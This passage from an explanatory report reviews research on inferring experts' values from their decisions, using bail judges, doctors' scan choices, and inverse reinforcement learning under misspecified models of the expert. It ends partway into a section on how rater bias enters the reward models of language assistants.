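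The test assumes that a judge who dislikes both failures to appear and needless detention should release defendants whose risk is below some threshold and detain the rest. The threshold depends on the judge's values, and the risk estimate takes into account anything the judge learned in the courtroom. Whatever the threshold is, no group of released defendants should fail to appear more often than a group of detained defendants would have if released. If one does, the judge has ranked defendants wrongly and could have done better by detaining some of the first group and releasing some of the second.

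In the earlier example, at most 47.5% of the strict judge's detainees would have failed to appear. Suppose the judge also releases some defendants with long records of missed court dates, and 55% of them fail to appear. No single risk threshold can justify both detaining the first group and releasing the second.

Rambachan proves that the test needs two assumptions. The first limits what the missing outcomes could be, since a judge with perfect private information could justify any pattern of releases. Random assignment to judges of differing leniency supplies that limit. The second restricts which characteristics can affect the judge's values. If those values can vary with every combination of age, charge and criminal record, then each combination can have its own threshold, and again no pattern counts as a mistake. Rambachan allowed the threshold to vary with the defendant's race, and in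 some versions also with age or the severity of the charge, but not with other characteristics such as previous missed court dates.

The data covered 569,256 cases and 265 judges between 2008 and 2013. Rambachan tested the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had at least 5,000. For each judge, he trained a statistical model on defendants whom other judges had released and used it to sort the judge's own defendants into ten groups by predicted risk. He then compared the released defendants in the riskier half with the detained defendants in the safer half.

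| Characteristics that may affect the judge's values | Judges who fail the test | After correcting for the number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% |

The correction limits the chance of wrongly accusing even one of the 25 judges to 5%. The headline result, that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes, refers to five of the 25 busiest judges. The 20% is a share of judges, not decisions, and it is a lower bound for that group because a judge can pass the test while making mistakes that the data are too limited to reveal. For every judge who failed, the largest error in ranking involved defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk.

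In those extreme groups, the judges acted as if high-risk and low-risk defendants differed less than they really did. The size of this underreaction still does not determine what a judge believes. Suppose two defendants have true risks of 80% and 20%. A judge who puts the risks at 67% and 33% underreacts by the same amount as one who puts them at 75% and 43%, but the second judge's odds are 1.5 times the first's for both defendants. Because this extra misjudgement applies equally to everyone, it has the same effect on decisions as being stricter and looks like a difference in values, as it did with the anchored doctor who halves every risk.

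Failing the test also doesn't show whether a judge's errors come from bias or noise. A judge who decided by tossing a coin would release many high-risk defendants and detain many low-risk ones, and would seem to underreact to risk because a coin toss doesn't depend on it. Failing the test therefore rejects the hypothesis that a judge makes the best use of accurate beliefs, but not the noisy-rational model.

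Unseen reasons seem to matter for many of the other decisions. Rambachan estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who failed. Replacing them only for defendants at the extremes of risk never made the worst-case outcome worse, and improved it by up to 20% for some ways of weighing detention against failures to appear. Replacing them for all defendants made it up to 25% worse for other weightings, probably because the judges had useful information about medium-risk defendants that the algorithm lacked.

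### How much missing information would excuse the expert

Many datasets contain neither outcomes for untested patients nor random assignment. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much information would have to be missing for the expert's choices to be right.

Benac and colleagues give the example of two treatments, A for patients with low blood pressure and B for those with high blood pressure. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, and the doctors always choose correctly. If the dataset omits blood pressure, applying ordinary IRL leads to the conclusion that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly 25% of the time. The missing blood pressure readings explain the data equally well. Benac and colleagues say that the choice between the explanations depends on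 whether one trusts the records or the doctors, and their method is based on trusting the doctors.

The method gives each patient n a hidden factor z, which can change the rewards of the treatments for that patient. It then looks for the smallest set of factors that makes the recorded actions nearly optimal:

minimise Σ ‖z(n)‖, subject to a total mismatch between recorded and optimal actions of at most ζ

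When every z is zero, this is ordinary IRL. A smaller ζ requires a closer match, and therefore larger hidden factors. The method penalises the size of the factors because a large enough factor could list everything the doctor did, which would explain any behaviour perfectly.

In practice, the algorithm first fits a single reward function to the recorded data. It then freezes that function and adds the hidden factors, so they explain only what the function could not. It also fixes how strongly a factor of a given size affects the reward, because otherwise it could make the factors look tiny by scaling up their effect.

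Benac and colleagues tested the method on navigation tasks, a cancer treatment simulator and intensive care records. The hidden factors grew in proportion to the amount of missing information, and hardly changed when unimportant features were missing. The factors also separated patients by the hidden circumstances behind their treatment.

If the experts were nearly optimal, the result gives the minimum amount of information missing from the dataset. It cannot show that this information exists. If doctors anchor on the wording of a triage note and the dataset omits the note, the method will correctly detect that something unrecorded affected their choices, but it will treat the anchor as a good reason. The measure is most useful when it is very small, because little unseen information is then needed to explain the experts' choices as nearly optimal, or when it is so large that no plausible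 observation could supply that much.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that more records cannot solve the problem, even if the learner knows exactly what a person would do in every situation.

They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, the procedure, biases included, that turns those wants into a policy. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. The learner has to find the right pair, but for any policy and any reward function there is a planner that connects them. The simplest such planner produces π whatever the reward function is. Observed behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

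Three extreme pairs make this concrete. Take a doctor who scans a patient with p = 0.2:

| Planner | Reward for scanning | Reward for not scanning | Resulting action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: chooses the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Scan |
| Fully anti-rational: chooses the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Scan |
| Indifferent: scans regardless of reward | 0 | 0 | Scan |

For a patient whom the doctor doesn't scan, the rewards for the two actions are swapped. In the rational pair, the doctor wants to do exactly what the doctor does, so every decision affected by anchoring or fatigue is treated as perfectly reflecting the doctor's values. In the anti-rational pair, the doctor wants the opposite and fails every time. All three pairs make the same predictions about every patient, so no observation of the doctor can distinguish them.

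The trick also works with realistic reward functions, because any planner and reward function can be reversed together. In the noisy-rational model, the probability of a scan is σ(β(pV − c)), which stays the same if β, V and c all change sign. The same choices therefore fit a doctor who wants to find clots and usually chooses accordingly, and one who wants to miss them and usually chooses badly. A machine that learned the first doctor's reward function would scan patients whose risk was above 10%, while one that learned the second's would scan only those whose risk was below 10%.

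A cautious machine cannot avoid the risk of a large loss by choosing a compromise policy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and others which implies that, for any policy the machine adopts, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. The machine cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour.

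Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. They then show why this does not help:

- A program for any compatible pair, including the true one, becomes a program for the policy with one short addition, which applies the planner to the reward function.
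- A program for the policy becomes a program for any of the three extreme pairs with another short addition. For the rational pair, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does.
- The extreme pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest compatible pair, whatever that is.
- Reversing the true pair takes only two minus signs, so a doctor who wants to miss clots is about as simple as one who wants to find them.

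This argument depends on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the true pair has a one-character name. The result holds for languages that can express these basic operations briefly, as ordinary languages can.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true pair is much more complex than the extreme ones, but this is less certain, and they present it as a conjecture. A true account of a person would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. Anchoring, for example, seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, which suggests that the policy alone does not determine this. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity cannot distinguish the true pair from its reverse.

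### Assumptions that break the tie

People routinely infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. A patient whose doctor orders a scan does not seriously consider that the doctor hopes to miss the clot. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others probably want and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these *normative assumptions*, because observation alone cannot supply them, and they hope that a few modest ones would let a learner infer the rest from data.

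Some of these assumptions are easy to accept. Most value-learning methods already require β to be positive, which excludes the noisy version of the anti-rational doctor. But this requirement does not distinguish the anchored doctor who halves every risk from an accurate doctor with V = 5, since both have a positive β.

To tell an error from an unseen reason, the learner needs an assumption about the expert's beliefs or values that doesn't come from the observed choices. Rambachan, for example, restricts which characteristics may affect a judge's values. This restriction may come from the law, which limits what judges ought to consider, or from earlier research. If it is wrong, and a judge does want to be lenient to some defendants with a history of missed court dates, Rambachan's test will count that preference as a mistake. Mullainathan and Obermeyer instead assume that doctors accept the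 clinical threshold for considering a test and would not knowingly leave patients above it untested.

These assumptions are much weaker than assuming that experts are always right or err only at random, and people can debate them openly. They also let a learner use outcomes as evidence. If it can assume that doctors want their patients to survive, a high death rate among untested patients is a reason to suspect an error.

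### Intervening as well as observing

Observation alone can also fail when the learner considers only one simple kind of bias. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success and learns from the results. The user draws a plausible success rate for each option from current beliefs and picks the option with the highest rate, a strategy called Thompson sampling. An observer sees which options the user picks but not the results.

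Suppose the user always recognises a success but mistakes half of all failures for successes. Options that succeed 40% and 60% of the time then seem to succeed 70% and 80% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really succeed 70% and 80% of the time would make the same choices with the same probabilities. Biechy and colleagues prove that the observer can do no better than guess which of the two users it faces, however long it watches.

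An observer that can intervene has more ways to tell whether a user is biased. In the second model, a user with confirmation bias becomes less likely to register an option's failures as their confidence in it grows. The observer makes one option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user eventually abandons it, but a biased user who was already confident hardly registers the failures and keeps choosing it. For any error rate the observer wants, a finite run of failures is enough, provided the user starts out confident enough.

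The two proofs concern different biases. Biechy and colleagues do not know whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias. Intervention does not always expose a fixed distortion either. A user who sometimes overlooks successes but never mistakes a failure for a success sees forced failures just as an unbiased user does.

Randomly assigning cases to judges or patients to shifts is already a kind of intervention, since it changes who decides without changing the case. A hospital could not make treatments fail in order to test its doctors, but it could vary what they see. For example, it could randomly leave the redundant mention of heart failure out of some triage notes. If doctors ordered more tests for clots when the mention was missing, hidden differences between the patients could not explain the increase.

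## How a wrong model of the expert distorts the inferred reward

A model of the demonstrator is *misspecified* when it doesn't match how the demonstrator actually chooses. Any model of human choice is probably misspecified to some degree. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that what matters is whether a mostly accurate model leads to a mostly accurate reward function. If it does, every improvement in models of how doctors and judges choose should also improve value learning. But if a slight error in the model can cause a huge error in the reward function, a better model may not help unless it is perfect.

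Two groups have proved theorems that seem to conflict about how errors in the model of the expert affect the inferred reward. One found that the error in the reward stays proportional to the error in the model under fairly natural conditions. The other found that arbitrarily small errors in the model can lead the learner to infer a reward function that has little to do with the true one.

### A small change in behaviour

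Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, describe a reward function by a list of numbers θ, such as V and c in the scan example. The true list is θ*, and the learner's maximum-likelihood estimate is θ̃. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance ‖θ̃ − θ*‖², and the error in the model by the *KL divergence* between the demonstrator's true policy π* and the assumed policy π̃. The KL divergence is the average of log(π*/π̃) over the choices the demonstrator makes, and it is zero when the two policies agree.

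Their first theorem is pessimistic. It applies when actions vary continuously, like the dose of a drug. For any assumed model, any set of recorded actions and any ε > 0, however small, there is a demonstrator whose divergence from the model is below ε in every situation, but for whom

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² > ½ × (the largest squared distance between any two candidate reward functions)

To prove this, Hong and colleagues construct a demonstrator who behaves exactly as the model predicts, except for a strong attraction to the recorded actions. For example, the demonstrator could be a doctor who is drawn to doses extremely close to the recorded ones, but only if the doctor's true values are θ*. The recorded doses are then the most likely ones for a doctor with those values. A learner that doesn't know about the attraction infers quite different values from the same doses. The divergence stays tiny because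 the favoured dose ranges are so narrow that they contain almost none of the total probability.

For the same reason, the result has little bearing on real experts. This doctor would almost never prescribe a dose inside those narrow ranges, so the doctor's records would rarely look like those in the proof. The construction also depends on continuous actions. A doctor who can only scan or not scan has no narrow range to favour, and any large change in the scan rate noticeably increases the divergence.

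### When the error stays in proportion

The second theorem is the optimistic one. It assumes that the policies are *strongly log-concave*: as θ varies, the logarithm of the probability of each choice curves downwards at a rate of at least some constant k > 0. (Hong and colleagues call this constant c, which is the cost of a scan here.) The expected error then satisfies

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/k) × (average KL divergence between π* and π̃ at θ*)

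where the average is over the situations the demonstrator actually meets.

With unlimited data, the learner chooses θ̃ because the assumed model fits the choices at least as well there as at θ*. The improvement in fit cannot exceed the divergence, because no model predicts the choices better on average than the true policy. If the fit falls away from its peak with a curvature of at least k, this bound on the improvement also limits how far θ̃ can be from θ*. This argument requires the curvature only of the assumed model, although Hong and colleagues require it of both policies.

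The anchored doctor is a test case for this limit. For patients with p = 0.2, the model predicts a scan rate of 73%, but the doctor scans only 50% of them. The divergence is 0.12. If the learner knows that V lies between 0 and 10, the curvature is at least 0.0079, so the squared error is at most 30.5 and the inferred V is off by at most 5.5. The learner infers V = 5, an error of 5, which is close to the limit.

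If the anchor appears in only 4.1% of notes, as in the triage study, the average divergence falls to 0.005 and the greatest possible error falls to 1.1, while the actual error is about 0.2. Because the limit applies to the squared error, the divergence has to fall to a quarter of its value to halve the possible error in V.

The guarantee also weakens quickly if the learner knows less in advance. Suppose V could be anything up to 30. At V = 30 the model predicts a scan 99% of the time, and small changes in V barely affect that prediction, so the curvature is close to zero. The theorem then rules out no value of V, because it allows an error of 30.

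Log-concavity can fail. Roughly, it requires that if an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it does not become more attractive again as the parameter rises further. Scanning meets this condition because a higher V always makes a scan more likely. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where moving up is the best action if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They warn that relying on the theorem where log-concavity fails could lead to catastrophically bad inferences without anyone noticing.

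Two corollaries connect the divergence to particular biases. The first concerns people with false beliefs about what their actions will lead to (*false dynamics*). If Δ is the largest total difference between the true and assumed beliefs about the results of an action, the divergence is at most

2|A|R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and γ is the *discount factor*, by which a person multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. The second corollary concerns *myopia*, or giving too little weight to later rewards. If the demonstrator's discount factor is γ* and the learner assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

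2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

Both limits shrink to zero as the bias does, but they are very loose. With the settings from one of Hong and colleagues' experiments (five actions, a top reward of 3 and γ = 0.98), the first limit is 75,000Δ. An error in beliefs of 0.01 would then allow a divergence of 750, which is too large to be informative.

### Grids and lunar landers

The experiments suggest that typical errors are much smaller than these limits. In three gridworlds (simple maps of squares), a simulated agent could head for a distant goal worth θ = 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Lava squares trapped the agent, and 30% of its moves went in an unintended direction. The learner knew everything about the reward except θ. Hong and colleagues gave some agents an illusion of control, so they underestimated the chance of an unintended move and took the dangerous route too readily.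 Other agents were myopic and settled for the waypoint. The error in θ grew with the bias, but less than proportionally to the divergence.

They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft, and others had not finished learning to fly.

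To test with real human errors, the researchers recorded ten people playing the game. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off centre. The researchers trained a single policy to imitate all ten players and treated it as the true demonstrator. They gave the learner a series of models that mixed near-optimal play with this human policy in different proportions. The more of the human policy the model contained, the more accurately the learner inferred the pad's position.

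This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The learner had to find only one number, so it had few ways to go wrong. The researchers also made each better model by mixing in more of the true policy, which moved it straight towards the right answer. A psychologist improving a model of doctors has no true policy to mix in, and may correct one bias while leaving another that used to offset it. However, Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan that used biases from psychology, and reward errors also shrank in those as the model improved.

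### Measuring the distance between reward functions

The pessimistic results come from a different definition of error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, treat a model of the demonstrator as a function that turns a reward function into a policy. The learner assumes f, but the demonstrator really follows g. Given unlimited data from someone with the true reward function R*, the learner settles on some R_h that explains the behaviour, so that f(R_h) = g(R*). The model f is *ε-robust* to misspecification with g if

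f(R1) = g(R2) implies d(R1, R2) ≤ ε, for all R1 and R2

where d is a distance between reward functions. In other words, whatever the demonstrator's true values are, the learner ends up no further than ε from them. The full definition also requires that f would be as accurate if it were correct, that f can explain every policy g produces, and that f and g differ.

Skalse and Abate reject the ordinary distance that Hong and colleagues use, because a machine acts on how a reward function ranks policies, not on the size of its numbers. In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they proved that two reward functions rank all policies identically only if they differ by some combination of three changes:

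- *Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- *Potential shaping* pays some reward early and takes back an equivalent amount later.
- *Redistribution* moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.

The *STARC distance* ignores all three. To compute it, one takes all the versions of a reward function that differ only by shaping and redistribution, picks the smallest, and scales it to length one. The distance between two reward functions is half the ordinary distance between the resulting vectors:

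d(R1, R2) = ½‖s(R1) − s(R2)‖

where s(R) is the scaled version of R. A distance of 0 means that the two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal, or unrelated, reward functions. By the formula, an angle of 60 degrees gives 0.5 and a right angle gives 0.71, but both are large errors. The distance also limits, from above and below, how much a machine could lose in the worst case by pursuing one reward function instead of the other.

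The two measures can disagree completely. In the table below, the STARC distances are for a doctor who sees the six risk levels from the original scan table and whose decisions do not affect which patient comes next.

| Reward functions compared | Ordinary distance | STARC distance | Effect on a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = 10, c = 1 and V = 20, c = 2 | 10.05 | 0 | None: both scan above a risk of 10% |
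| V = 10, c = 1 and V = 5, c = 1 | 5 | 0.18 | The threshold rises from 10% to 20% |
| V = 0.1, c = 0.01 and V = −0.1, c = −0.01 | 0.2 | 1 | It scans exactly the wrong patients |

The last row also illustrates one of Skalse and Abate's theorems. With β = 1, a doctor with the first of these reward functions scans 50.25% of patients with p = 0.2, and a doctor with the second scans 49.75%. The two doctors have opposite values but behave almost identically, so a tiny error in the observed scan rate could lead the learner to infer the wrong reward function. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model, including the noisy-rational one, can guarantee a STARC distance below 1 when the observed policy may differ slightly from the true one.

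Few doctors care so little about their patients, so a learner could exclude very small reward functions. That doesn't restore the guarantee, because potential shaping can make a reward function arbitrarily large without affecting behaviour. But the learner could also exclude reward functions that are large only because of potential shaping.

### Small errors about discounting and risk

Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner's discount factor differs at all from the demonstrator's, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. The theorem covers optimal and noisy-rational demonstrators in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

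They explain it with a choice between a direct route and a detour. Suppose a doctor can discharge a patient now, or book a follow-up visit and discharge the patient afterwards. We can change any reward function by adding 950 to the reward for booking the visit and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for the later discharge. If the discount factor γ is 0.95, the changes cancel, since 950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0. A learner that assumes γ = 0.95 therefore cannot distinguish the new reward function from the old one. But if the doctor's γ is actually 0.96, the changes add up to 950 − 960 = −10, which is enough to reverse any preference for the follow-up visit worth less than 10.

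A smaller gap between the discount factors would require larger additions for the same effect, but the theorem doesn't limit their size. Large enough additions dominate the rest of the reward function. Adding them to the original reward function and subtracting them from it then gives two reward functions that rank policies in nearly opposite orders, although the learner's model predicts the same behaviour for both. The distance between the two is almost 1, so any reward function the learner infers must be at least about 0.5 from one of them.

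The theorem about false dynamics works in the same way and applies directly to anchoring. In the scan example, finding a clot is worth V − c = 9 and a clear scan is worth −c = −1, so scanning a patient with a 20% risk is worth 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 on average. The average is also 1 under a second reward function, where finding a clot is worth −3,991 and a clear scan is worth 999. A learner that assumes a risk of 20% therefore cannot tell the two reward functions apart. At a risk of 21%, a scan is worth 1.1 under the first and −48.9 under the second. If the learner is wrong about the doctor's risk estimate by just one percentage point, a reward function that seems to explain the doctor's choices very well can in fact explain them very badly.

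### Why the two answers differ

Data on patients at other levels of risk would show that the absurd reward function is wrong. At a risk of 10%, it makes a scan worth 500, so a doctor with those values would scan nearly all of these patients, whereas the doctor in the example scans half of them. The learner can use this evidence only if it assumes that finding a clot is worth the same for every patient. Skalse and Abate's theorem allows the reward to differ in every situation, so the doctor's behaviour towards one patient is no evidence about the rewards for another.

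The class of candidate reward functions therefore accounts for much of the disagreement. Hong and colleagues' experiments had the learner search along a single line of reward functions, which excluded large additions that cancel out, and assumed that only one reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this last assumption, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge the limitation. With the restricted reward pV − c, the result V̂ = V × p′/p from the anchoring section applies, so a doctor who acts on 21% instead of 20% leads the learner to infer V̂ = 10.5 instead of 10. The error in the inferred reward is then proportional to the learner's error about the doctor's belief.

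Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the class might avoid some of their negative results. It is hard to do this without excluding the true reward function. If finding a clot really is worth more in a young patient than in a dying one, a learner that assumes a single V will be wrong for both.

The two groups also seek different kinds of guarantee. Hong and colleagues' optimistic theorem concerns the average error over the datasets that a demonstrator is likely to produce. Skalse and Abate's definition has to hold for every possible true reward function, so a single counterexample violates it, however unusual. Skalse and Abate note that their framework can also give a guarantee with high probability, if the true reward function probably belongs to a set of simple functions and the learner searches only that set. Hong and colleagues' first theorem is also a worst-case result, and it is as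 pessimistic as any that Skalse and Abate prove.

For experts such as doctors, the most relevant setting is a fairly simple reward function fitted to varied records. There, small biases should cause small errors, and the fears about arbitrarily tiny biases seem exaggerated. But the biases in the earlier examples are large, so even errors proportional to them would be large. The more freedom engineers give the reward function to vary from case to case, the more the pessimistic theorems apply.

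In both cases, as in the earlier examples, a model of the expert can fit the demonstrations well and still lead to the wrong reward. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the maximum-entropy model can explain any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, regardless of how the demonstrator actually chooses.

### A wrong noise level

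If the demonstrator is noisy-rational with a constant β and the learner assumes a different constant, the error is harmless even by Skalse and Abate's strict standard. The inferred reward function is at a STARC distance of zero from the true one, because choices depend only on β times the reward, so the learner compensates for the wrong β by scaling every reward up or down. If the doctor's β is 0.5 but the learner assumes 1, it infers V = 5 and c = 0.5, and a machine that acts on these numbers still scans when the risk is above 10%.

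This works only if the learner can rescale the whole reward function. If it takes c = 1 as known and still assumes β = 1, it can explain the doctor's lower scan rate only through V. From the patients with p = 0.2 it infers V = 7.5, which moves the threshold to 13%. Fixing part of the reward using outside information helps when β is right or unknown, but when the assumed β is wrong, it leads the learner to infer the wrong threshold.

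The doctor's β must also be the same for every decision. Suppose the doctor has β = 1 in quiet hours, when patients have p = 0.05, and β = 0.25 in crowded hours, when they have p = 0.4. The doctor scans 38% of the quiet-hours patients and 68% of the crowded-hours patients, so she chooses the better option more often than not in both cases. But a learner that assumes a constant β fits a straight line through the two log-odds and infers that scans become worthwhile at a risk of 19%.

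If the learner valued scans separately for each group, it would choose the right action for both. However, it would value a scan for high-risk patients at 0.75 instead of 3, so a machine using that value to allocate one scanner among many patients would give the high-risk patients too little priority.

Anchors and habits affect the expert's choices differently from a change in β. The log-odds of a scan form a line when plotted against risk. A different constant β multiplies the line's slope and intercept by the same number, so the line still crosses zero at the same risk. An anchor that halves every estimate of risk changes only the slope, and a habit changes only the intercept. In the table, the learner can choose V, c and β to fit the line.

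| The doctor, with V = 10 and c = 1 | Log-odds of a scan | Risk above which the learner would scan |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, β = 1 | 10p − 1 | 10% |
| Unbiased, β = 0.5 | 5p − 0.5 | 10% |
| Anchored, so that every risk seems half as large | 5p − 1 | 20% |
| Used to scanning 20% of patients, rested | 10p − 2.4 | 24% |
| Used to scanning 20% of patients, tired | 5p − 1.9 | 38% |

Tiredness halves the doctor's reliability in both the second and last rows, but in the last row the habit turns that loss into a further shift. A learner that adjusts only the overall noise level therefore cannot correct for workload, even if workload affects only how much effort attention takes.

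The line also differs from one hospital to the next because of local habits. Most models of human error don't allow for change within one person either. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that several well-known models, including those of false beliefs and of consistent deviations from the best action, assume that a person's policy stays fixed over time. A doctor whose policy changes between morning and evening, or after moving to another city, doesn't fit that assumption.

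### Options the expert did not have

The learner can also be wrong about which options the expert was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping keeps them from noticing a larger, cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packets will infer that the shopper prefers flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

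Suppose a hospital's scanner is closed during 30% of visits and the records don't mention it. The doctor with V = 10 scans 73% of patients with p = 0.2 when the scanner is open, and so 51% of them overall. The learner treats every missing scan as a decision not to scan and infers V = 5.2. It would make much the same mistake about a doctor who reads "heart failure" in the triage note and, in 30% of cases, doesn't consider a clot.

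This suggests that anchoring can also be modeled as a failure to consider a diagnosis. If the note only lowers the doctor's estimate of the risk, strong evidence can overcome it. A doctor who treats a 60% risk as 30% will still scan 88% of patients at that risk. If the note instead stops the doctor from considering a clot in 30% of cases, the scan rate cannot exceed 70%, however high the risk.

Freedman and colleagues simulated five kinds of mistake that a robot can make about a person's available options. In each trial, a simulated person showed the robot the best path available to them across a grid with patches of lava, and the robot inferred how much the person disliked lava and delay. *Regret* is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. A negative figure means the mistake happened to help. Each row covers 24 trials.

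| The robot's assumed list of options | Could the person choose the best option on either list? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Omits some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Includes all real options and some false ones | Yes | −0.04 |
| Omits some real options and includes false ones | Yes | −0.001 |
| Includes all real options and some false ones | No | 0.23 |
| Omits some real options and includes false ones | No | 2.06 |

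The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, because the robot usually found the same path anyway. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. In those cases, the person chose the best of some poor options, but the robot compared that choice only with better ones, so it concluded that the person wanted to spend a long time in lava.

A doctor could mislead a learner in the same way. Suppose a small hospital has no CT scanner, and the doctor orders an ultrasound of the legs instead of sending the patient home. A learner that thinks the choice was between an ultrasound and a CT scan will infer that the doctor prefers the less informative test. If the learner's list of options also included sending the patient home, the choice would at least be evidence that the doctor wanted to look for a clot. Freedman and colleagues therefore recommend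 erring towards a long list of options. A long list does not guarantee an accurate estimate, though. In the example of the closed scanner, the learner's list included every option the doctor really had, and the estimate of V was still only about half the true value.

They also prove that some mistakes are neutral on average. If the person would make the same choice from either list, and each list is as likely to be the real one as the assumed one, then swapping the two lists turns every harmful mistake into an equally likely helpful one. In practice, mistakes are unlikely to be this balanced. An engineer working from hospital records will probably miss that a scanner was closed more often than wrongly assume that one was.

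Most of these trials used random lists, but one used a plausible human bias. The person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed the person had also considered a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. That extra path led to a regret of 0.67.

### Taking the reward to a new setting

Engineers usually want a reward function because they plan to use it somewhere new, such as another hospital. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) studies a learner that watches an expert in several environments and must then perform well in all of them. Most of the paper assumes that the expert is noisy-rational with a known level of noise, but a lemma in the appendix covers experts who are slightly wrong.

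The lemma assumes that the expert behaves as if pursuing a nearby but mistaken reward function, the same one in every environment. Let ε_mis be the most that the expert's own behaviour loses in any of these environments, judged by the true reward function. Then, apart from constant factors,

learner's loss ≲ estimation error + ε_mis

The estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations if the learner chooses informative environments. The second term remains no matter how many demonstrations the expert provides, so the learned reward function transfers about as well as the expert's own behaviour, including its mistakes. In an environment unlike any the learner has seen, parts of the reward that no earlier environment revealed can cause a further loss.

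Assuming the wrong level of noise causes a loss in this setting. If the learner misjudges the expert's β by some fraction, the upper limit on ε_mis grows with the square of that fraction, so the limit for a 10% error is one twenty-fifth of the limit for a 50% error. Skalse and Abate found no such loss because they compare only how reward functions rank policies. Villin and colleagues' machine instead randomises its choices at a fixed level, as the expert does, so the size of the rewards affects how often it errs. A machine that always took the best action would avoid this loss.

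The lemma offers limited reassurance about the biases in this report, because "nearby" is a strict condition. In the scan example with β = 1, it would cover a doctor who acts as if V were between about 9.6 and 10.4, but not the anchored doctor, who acts as if V were 5. The condition becomes much stricter for long tasks. Under the settings of Villin and colleagues' experiments, which used 100 steps, the expert's reward function could differ from the true one by only about five millionths of the largest size allowed. The condition may be stricter than necessary, but their experiments do not test this, because every simulated expert pursued the true reward function with the assumed level of noise.

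The requirement that the mistaken reward function be the same everywhere is also hard to meet. A doctor who always halves the risk meets it, because V = 5 describes the doctor's choices in any hospital. A doctor who halves the risk only when a nurse mentions heart failure does not meet it if nurses mention heart failure more often in some hospitals than in others. The cardiologists in Molitor's study don't meet it either, because their practice changed as soon as they moved.

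## How rater bias enters the reward models of language assistants

Companies that build language assistants use preference learning on a large scale. The demonstrator is a *rater*, who reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A neural network, the *reward model*, learns to give higher scores to the answers that raters pick, and further training pushes the assistant towards high-scoring answers. The reward model is far more flexible than the model in the scan example, which had only two numbers, V and c, so it can treat almost any feature of an answer, such as its length or warmth, as something raters value.

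### From a label to the assistant's answer

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, follow a bias through each stage of this process. Suppose raters in their normal state prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability p0. A share f of the labels comes from raters in some other state, perhaps distress, which adds δ to that probability. Across all the labels, the probability of preferring answer 1 is

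p = p0 + fδ

If p0 = 0.50, f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, then p = 0.53. Because the bias is systematic, collecting more labels does not bring p back to 0.50. If raters share their state because they work for the same contractor, the shift stays the same size but the labels contain less information. By the formula for doctors from the same region, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, are equivalent to 48 independent raters.

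The reward model then sets the difference between the two answers' rewards to the log-odds of the preference. These log-odds are zero at 0.50 and log(0.53/0.47) = 0.12 at 0.53, so the raters' state alone gives Answer 1 a reward advantage of 0.12.

In the last stage, *policy optimisation*, an algorithm adjusts the assistant to raise its average reward. Engineers subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model, equal to the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one times a coefficient λ. The best policy under this penalty is

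π(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ)

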